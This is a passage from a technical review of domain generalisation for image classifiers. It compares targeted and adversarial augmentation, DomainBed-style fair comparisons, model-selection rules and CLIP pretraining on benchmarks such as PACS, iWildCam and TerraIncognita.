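| iWildCam (F1) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls (F1) | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | – | 75.3% | – | 90.5% |

An earlier study of iWildCam fitted a line relating performance at familiar cameras to performance at new ones. The targeted method lies above that line, so it has effective robustness. General augmentations moved models along the line, so they improved the classifier without making it more robust in this sense.

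Gao and colleagues explain the advantage with a linear regression model. Let $p$ be the number of features that vary between domains, $D$ the number of training domains, and $C$ the extra error of a model that ignores all $p$ features. Each domain may contain unlimited data. Then the expected extra error in new domains satisfies

$$E_{\text{none}}\ \ge\ C\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big),\qquad E_{\text{all}}=C,\qquad E_{\text{targeted}}=O\Big(\frac{C\log D}{D}\Big)$$

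for no augmentation, for randomising all the varying features, and for randomising only the useless ones. With few domains, a model can memorise which useless features go with which site, and more images from the same sites don't correct this. Suppose there are 5 useful features, 500 useless ones and 200 training domains, and the features' variance between domains is ten times that within a domain. By the full theorems, the extra error is then at least 60% of $C$ without augmentation and at most 7% of $C$ with the targeted kind.

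The experiments only partly match the theory. It predicts that randomising every varying feature is worse than no augmentation, but pasting animals onto backgrounds from anywhere improved on no augmentation by 4.5 points. Using only backgrounds from the same habitat added another 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls.

The last comparison suggests that an adversarial search over all backgrounds would tend to choose pictures of elephants in Guatemalan forests, because a classifier that uses habitat has a high loss on them. Training on these pictures would teach the classifier to ignore habitat, which is a useful cue at every real site. Gao and colleagues sampled their backgrounds at random, so they didn't test this.

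Similar transformations can have opposite effects. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) tested the standard operations one at a time and found none that always helped. A general colour change improved results on most datasets but harmed them on the Camelyon17 slides, where varying the stain colours works so well. Robey also found that replacing a transformation learned from the data with standard augmentations gave worse results on these slides.

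### Letting the target images define the shift

Targeted augmentation requires an expert to identify what varies. D-GAP, the amplitude-mixing method of Wang and colleagues, gets this information from unlabelled target images. This makes it a domain adaptation method, but it is relevant here because its synthetic images contain part of the real shift by construction. The table shows the effect of the amplitude changes without the full method's pixel blending. Galaxy10 consists of galaxy images from two telescopes.

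| Dataset | What differs between domains | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy10 (accuracy) | Resolution and colour | 93.6% → 95.1% | 54.3% → 77.9% |
| BirdCalls (F1) | Microphone and habitat | 73.1 → 73.4 | 30.1 → 37.6 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | Stain and tissue density | 92.3% → 98.3% | 91.4% → 95.7% |
| iWildCam (F1) | Scenery | 46.4 → 52.0 | 31.2 → 35.6 |

The gain from amplitude mixing was by far the largest on Galaxy10, where the telescopes differ largely in sharpness and colour, both of which amplitude changes can imitate. On iWildCam, where the scenery changes, the gain was smaller at new cameras than at familiar ones. Without a trend line for these models, it is unclear whether amplitude mixing produced any effective robustness on iWildCam or Camelyon17.

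Like an adversary, D-GAP uses the gradient of the loss to decide where to make the largest changes. Wang and colleagues compared this with fixed maps that concentrate the mixing on low frequencies, high frequencies or a ring between them. The gradient-guided map beat the best fixed one by 0.3 points on Camelyon17, 0.8 on iWildCam, 2.3 on BirdCalls and 2.9 on Galaxy10. A D-GAP training step took 90 milliseconds, compared with 24 for ordinary training.

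*Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that mixed amplitudes at random. That version already beat general-purpose methods by 3.0 points on iWildCam, 4.9 on Camelyon17, 6.4 on BirdCalls and 9.1 on Galaxy10. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from mixing in the right kind of variation, with a smaller part coming from the search for sensitive frequencies.

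The D-GAP experiments include a rough check on whether the sensitive frequencies depend on the domain or the class. On Galaxy10, the top 30% most sensitive frequencies overlapped by 58% between images of different classes from one telescope, and by 55% between images of the same class from different telescopes. The difference is in the expected direction and also appears on OfficeHome, but it is small.

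### Worst-case methods on real data

The pictures in PACS, VLCS and TerraIncognita are unmodified, so any gain a worst-case method makes on them is an example of synthetic training helping under a natural shift. Results outside these benchmarks are mixed. PhaseAT improved accuracy on slides from unseen hospitals, and PASTA's amplitude noise helped networks trained on game images to label real streets, but DR-DG usually lost accuracy even as its certified loss improved.

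A larger study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), compared 26 algorithms, including ADA and its maximum-entropy variant. It evaluated more than 100,000 models on 168 pairs of source and target data, including iWildCam, Camelyon17 and satellite images. Standard augmentations such as RandAugment and AugMix gave the best overall results on both synthetic and real datasets. As in the digit and PACS comparisons, random operations may have beaten adversarial pixel changes because rotations and colour changes resemble real differences between domains more closely than fine noise does.

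Jeon and colleagues also report that a method that helps with one type of shift tends to help with others. This finding is not directly comparable with the less optimistic ImageNet results from 2020, because Jeon and colleagues studied spurious correlations, under-represented groups and attribute values missing from the source, often created within one dataset. Coping with both a missing background colour and a misleading one does not show that a model can move from artificial images to real ones.

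### When should robustness carry over?

These results suggest that robustness should carry over when the adversary's search space contains the variation that separates the real domains. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, proves a version of this condition for linear models. Suppose the shift moves inputs in one direction without changing their labels, and training adds a penalty on the model's sensitivity in certain directions. If the penalty has strength $c$ in the direction of the shift and overall weight $\lambda$, the squared change in the model's output falls from $D_0$ to

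$$D=\frac{D_0}{(1+2\lambda c)^2}$$

With $\lambda=2$ and $c=1$, only 4% of the effect remains. If the penalty covers a different direction, $c=0$ and the full effect remains however large $\lambda$ is. Spreading the same total penalty over ten directions gives $c=0.1$ and leaves 51%. A broad search space is therefore safer when the direction is unknown, but most of the penalty then falls on shifts that never occur.

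Rajput illustrated the principle on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, by adding test noise in 16 known directions. Removing the network's sensitivity in those directions raised accuracy from 39.9% to 75.8%. Treating all directions equally gave 65.5%, and treating 16 wrong ones gave 44.1%. The shift was artificial and known in advance, and Rajput removed the sensitivity directly rather than through training. Ordinary penalties at practical strengths didn't always separate the right directions from the wrong ones.

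In a further test on CIFAR-10, two networks each did better on the disturbance they were trained for. The network trained for random noise classified 73.8% of noisy images correctly, compared with 62.2% for the adversarially trained network. Under adversarial attack, the noise-trained network was right on 16.6% of images and the adversarially trained one on 44.6%.

Natural shifts are harder to describe in such terms. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) compared the power spectra of CIFAR-10 and several shifted versions of it. CIFAR-10.1, a natural shift made up of new photographs, differs from the original mainly at low frequencies, as do images with altered brightness or contrast. Added noise changes mostly high frequencies, so an adversary that produces fine noise is a poor match for this shift. But matching the frequency band can't be enough, because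 training on brightness changes gave ImageNet models no substantial effective robustness. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also found no single measure, of frequency or anything else, that consistently explained which models were robust.

No direct test of the condition seems to exist for worst-case domains. Such a test would need a real shift, an adversary, and some search spaces that contain the shift and some that don't. The closest experiments each lack at least one of these.

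| Experiment | Real target shift | Adversarial search | Source of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajput, Fashion-MNIST | No | No | Known by construction |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes | No, random changes | Expert knowledge |
| CNS-Bench fine-tuning | Yes | No, fixed shifts | Shifts chosen to resemble the test set |
| D-GAP | Yes | Partly, guided by gradients | Unlabelled target images |

In all four, the match depended on information about the target, which single-source domain generalisation rules out. A developer with slides from several hospitals can at least check whether the adversary can make one hospital's slides resemble another's, but a developer with slides from only one hospital has no others to compare the adversary's output with.

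## Do the gains survive fair comparison and large-scale pretraining?

Many methods in this field beat competing methods by only a point or two, and a difference that small can come from a better network, more careful tuning or use of the target data. Some published gains shrank or disappeared when researchers held these things constant. Large pretrained models do better on the standard benchmarks than adversarial synthesis has, but they may have seen the target styles during pretraining, which complicates the comparison.

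### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 because published results came from different networks, data splits and tuning, and some researchers hadn't explained how they chose their settings. DomainBed tests every algorithm the same way. For each held-out domain, it trains networks with 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate, and picks one by a stated rule. They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. For every dataset except the digits, they used a ResNet-50 with random crops, flips and colour changes. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used a ResNet-18.

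The table shows average accuracy over seven datasets for ERM and for the best of the eight specialised methods.

| Rule for choosing the settings | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out images from the source domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Accuracy on source domains left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Accuracy on images from the target domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) |

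No method beat ERM by more than a point under any rule. On PACS, ERM reached 85.7%, higher than the best published result the researchers found, 84.5%. They attribute this to the larger network, the augmentation and the tuning, and note that some rival methods might also improve with the same changes.

None of the eight methods synthesised a worst-case domain, so the 2020 result isn't direct evidence against synthesis. The closest was a form of DRO that gives more weight to source domains with larger errors. It averaged 65.5%, and most of its shortfall against ERM came from DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%.

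Amplitude mixing did poorly in a similar test. FACT had beaten its own baseline on PACS, but when Kim and colleagues ran it without SWAD on the five DomainBed datasets, it averaged 63.5%, slightly below the published 64.2% for ERM, though it still beat ERM by two points on PACS.

Baselines copied from earlier papers can also exaggerate a gain. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* reran ERM on TerraIncognita and got 49.0%, compared with the benchmark's 46.1%. Using the new figure reduces PAPT++'s lead over ERM from 9.1 points to 6.2. Another method, IB-ERM, dropped from a published 56.4% to 50.3% in the rerun, only 1.3 points above ERM.

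### How strong should the adversary be?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. For worst-case synthesis, the most important setting is usually the adversary's strength. In ordinary machine learning, developers choose the value that does best on held-out data resembling the test data. Here the only held-out data come from the source, where preparing for other domains may bring little benefit. The numbers in this table are invented to show the problem.

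| Adversary | Source: held-out photographs | Target: sketches | Target: photographs from another camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 97% | 62% | 91% |
| Strong | 95% | 70% | 88% |

Validation on the source selects the weak adversary, which is the right choice if the target is another camera but eight points worse than a stronger one if the target is sketches. The source photographs are the same in both cases, so validating on them can't determine which adversary to use. Similarly, on real data, a much stronger search raised PAPT++'s accuracy on PACS but lowered it on VLCS. But source validation can work, as AGFA's results on PACS and OfficeHome showed.

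A developer with several source domains can instead leave one out, train on the rest, and see which setting does best on the one left out. This method is closer to the real task, but it did worse than ordinary validation in DomainBed. Much of the difference came from Coloured MNIST, where leaving out a domain changes how colour relates to the label. Over the other six datasets, ERM averaged 68.7% with this method and 69.5% with ordinary validation.

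In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tried to improve on ordinary validation with a new rule for choosing settings. The rule took the 16 of 64 settings that scored best on ordinary validation, then chose the one with the highest left-out score, which is the average accuracy on left-out source domains minus a penalty for variation between them. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on TerraIncognita and on SVIRO, a set of car-interior images. For all 14 target domains, the rule's choice had a better left-out score than ordinary validation's choice, but accuracy rose on only five targets and fell on nine. The average gain was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0.

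Zaveri also tried giving extra weight to the worst left-out domain, which applies the worst-case principle to model selection. This lowered accuracy on PACS by 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. Both experiments trained a ResNet-18 briefly and tuned settings such as the learning rate, so they are only indirect evidence about adversary strength.

With a single source domain, researchers can't hold out another source domain for validation, and some tune on the target instead. *PEER pressure* (2025), which proposes a single-source method, reports doing so and cites earlier work as precedent. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also selects its models on data from the test domain, even though it has several source domains. This violates the premise of domain generalisation that the target domain is unseen. In DomainBed, selecting models on test-domain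 data raised ERM's accuracy by 1.9 points on average and by 5.5 points on TerraIncognita.

Part of such an advantage can be luck. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 1.9 points above the average. One point is a modest assumption, since Zaveri found standard deviations of about 1.2 points on SVIRO and 2.3 on TerraIncognita from changing only the random seed. The newest single-source methods lead AdvST by about one point when trained on PACS photographs. But *PEER pressure* repeated its comparison with two validation sets made from source images, and its method stayed ahead.

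One of those sets follows Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*. They alter each held-out source image ten times, using 76 transformations in ten groups. When they used these images to choose between methods, the chosen models reached over 98% of the accuracy of models chosen on the target, compared with about 85% for ordinary validation. For choosing a learning rate, the relative improvement was only 1.6%.

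The same images could be used to set an adversary's strength, as long as the adversary doesn't train on the transformations used to make them. AdvST, for example, would look better than it is if the validation images were rotated and recoloured in the same ways as its training images. Efthymiadis and colleagues avoid this by training with half of the transformation groups, validating with the other half and then swapping them. But the 76 transformations still have to resemble the real shift, and the same difficulty arises when choosing the ambiguity set.

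### Strong pretrained models

The networks in DomainBed started from ImageNet weights. Many recent methods start from CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a horse". The table combines Kim and colleagues' comparison with the results Teterwak, Saito and colleagues reported for a CLIP-type model in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024). Its averages cover five datasets.

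| Starting network | Training on the source domains | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ERM | 84.2% | 47.8% | 64.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SWAD | 88.1% | 50.0% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AGFA | 89.3% | 52.4% | 68.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | None | 97.0% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ERM | 85.2% | 39.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | SWAD | 92.4% | 49.0% | 72.2% |
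| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIPood | 96.8% | 58.5% | 78.1% |

CLIP beats AGFA on average without any training on the source domains, although it is 19 points behind on camera-trap photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers CLIP's average by six points, leaving it little better than the ResNet-50. Weight averaging recovers this loss, adding 6.7 points to ERM with CLIP, compared with 2.7 with the ResNet-50. CLIPood, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original, does best.

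A simpler remedy is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear classifier on its features. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that this reached 98.6% accuracy on PACS with a larger CLIP model and 96.1% with DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. The CLIP result leaves 1.4 points of error, about as much as the adversary contributes to AGFA's accuracy on PACS.

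### Did pretraining already cover the target?

Teterwak and colleagues asked whether these results come from better generalisation or from what the model learned in pretraining. They found that a target image's similarity to its nearest neighbour among 400 million pretraining images only weakly predicted accuracy. *Alignment*, the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and its correct label before fine-tuning, was a better predictor. A sketch of a horse may resemble many pretraining pictures without CLIP having learned to connect them with the word "horse".

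They split the target images at an alignment of 0.21. They discarded those below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often had the class name written in the picture.

| Training | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
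| Trained on the target as well | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Every method did much worse on the poorly aligned images. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit features from pretraining and learn few new ones that generalise. Some of the drop occurs because poorly aligned images are inherently harder. They tend to show smaller objects, for instance, and even a model trained on the target domain loses 15 points on them.

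The gap between CLIPood and that model, which allows for this difficulty, is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. TerraIncognita accounts for much of both gaps. Without it, they shrink to 0.4 and 7.6 points, so the conclusion still holds on the other four datasets. On poorly aligned images, the best methods still score ten points above ERM.

### Training CLIP without drawings

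Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested the effect of pretraining more directly by controlling which styles the model saw. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each, and tested them on datasets with pictures of the wrong kind removed.

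| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The accuracy ratio on renditions between models trained with and without them was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. Removing near-copies of the test images isn't enough to exclude renditions, since at least 11 million remained in the training data of an earlier study that did this.

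CLIP's 97% on PACS is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a style it has never seen. A developer who simply needs to classify sketches can still use it, and the fact that it has seen sketches is then an advantage. The distinction matters for shifts that are rare on the web, such as a new hospital scanner. (The same concern applies to image generators used as adversaries.)

### Are the standard benchmarks too easy?

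Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, argue that the usual benchmarks are now too easy for models like CLIP, which does well on them without fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, scored by their distance from ImageNet. On the most distant datasets, every method that updated the whole network did worse than the original CLIP.

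Their distance score combines how unfamiliar the images are with how unfamiliar the class names are. The combined score correlated at −0.76 with accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with −0.61 for the class-name part alone and −0.10 for the image part alone. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from new classes, which makes the test partly a different task from domain generalisation, where the classes normally stay fixed.

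Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet. Its accuracy on DomainNet sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but it also lost five points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the model forgot more than the styles. When they then fine-tuned this altered model on ImageNet with MIRO, its accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 52.7% to 33.2%. Methods like MIRO, which preserve pretrained knowledge, can evidently fail when the relevant knowledge is missing.

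Their own method, CLIP-DCA, adds 4,096 generated pictures in 512 styles and trains the classifier to ignore style. It averaged 52.1% on the 33 datasets, compared with 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Using the pictures only to teach the model about styles gave 49.1%, so the added variety helped little unless the classifier was also trained to ignore style. The generator may also have reintroduced styles that the model had just unlearned.

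Other papers agree that the benchmarks need to change. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) argues that current benchmarks have too few classes and images to test CLIP properly. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) argues that researchers should test whether a model stays robust after fine-tuning on one source or a mixture of sources.

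### Where adversarial synthesis stands

Comparisons under a single protocol favour simpler methods. In Jeon and colleagues' large study, for example, standard augmentations did better than ADA. AGFA and PAPT++ look stronger, but no comparison of that size seems to include them.

A recent benchmark outside image classification found mixed results for specialised methods, though none of those tested synthesised worst-case domains. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and sensor data. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That fits their results for sentiment analysis, where the best method led by one point, but the best method for diagnosing motor faults led by 8.3 points. Their finding that no method wins consistently is better supported. For example, one method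 that was among the best at recognising actions in kitchen videos did slightly worse than ERM at diagnosing motor faults.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns strong pretrained models. There are no published results for any of the worst-case methods discussed here with CLIP or DINOv2 as the classifier, and Teterwak and colleagues didn't include any of these methods in their comparison. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* tested networks up to ResNet-152, which is large but belongs to the same older family. Convention partly explains this gap. *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, for example, uses the same networks as earlier papers so that the results are comparable.

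The closest evidence comes from PhaseAT, which lost most of its benefit on tissue slides when the same network started from ImageNet weights. It still helped a vision transformer, so pretraining doesn't always make an adversary redundant. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* that image features from CLIP and DINOv2 carry substantial information about which domain a picture came from, which an adversary could still work on.

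Specialised data probably offer the most room for improvement. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that a method that kept a pretrained biomedical model's features fixed did better than ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset. On TerraIncognita, the best CLIP-based result in Teterwak and colleagues' comparison is 58.5%, while a model that also trained on the target camera reached 92.4%. AGFA and PAPT++ both improved a ResNet-50 on this dataset, but nobody has reported whether they also improve CLIP.
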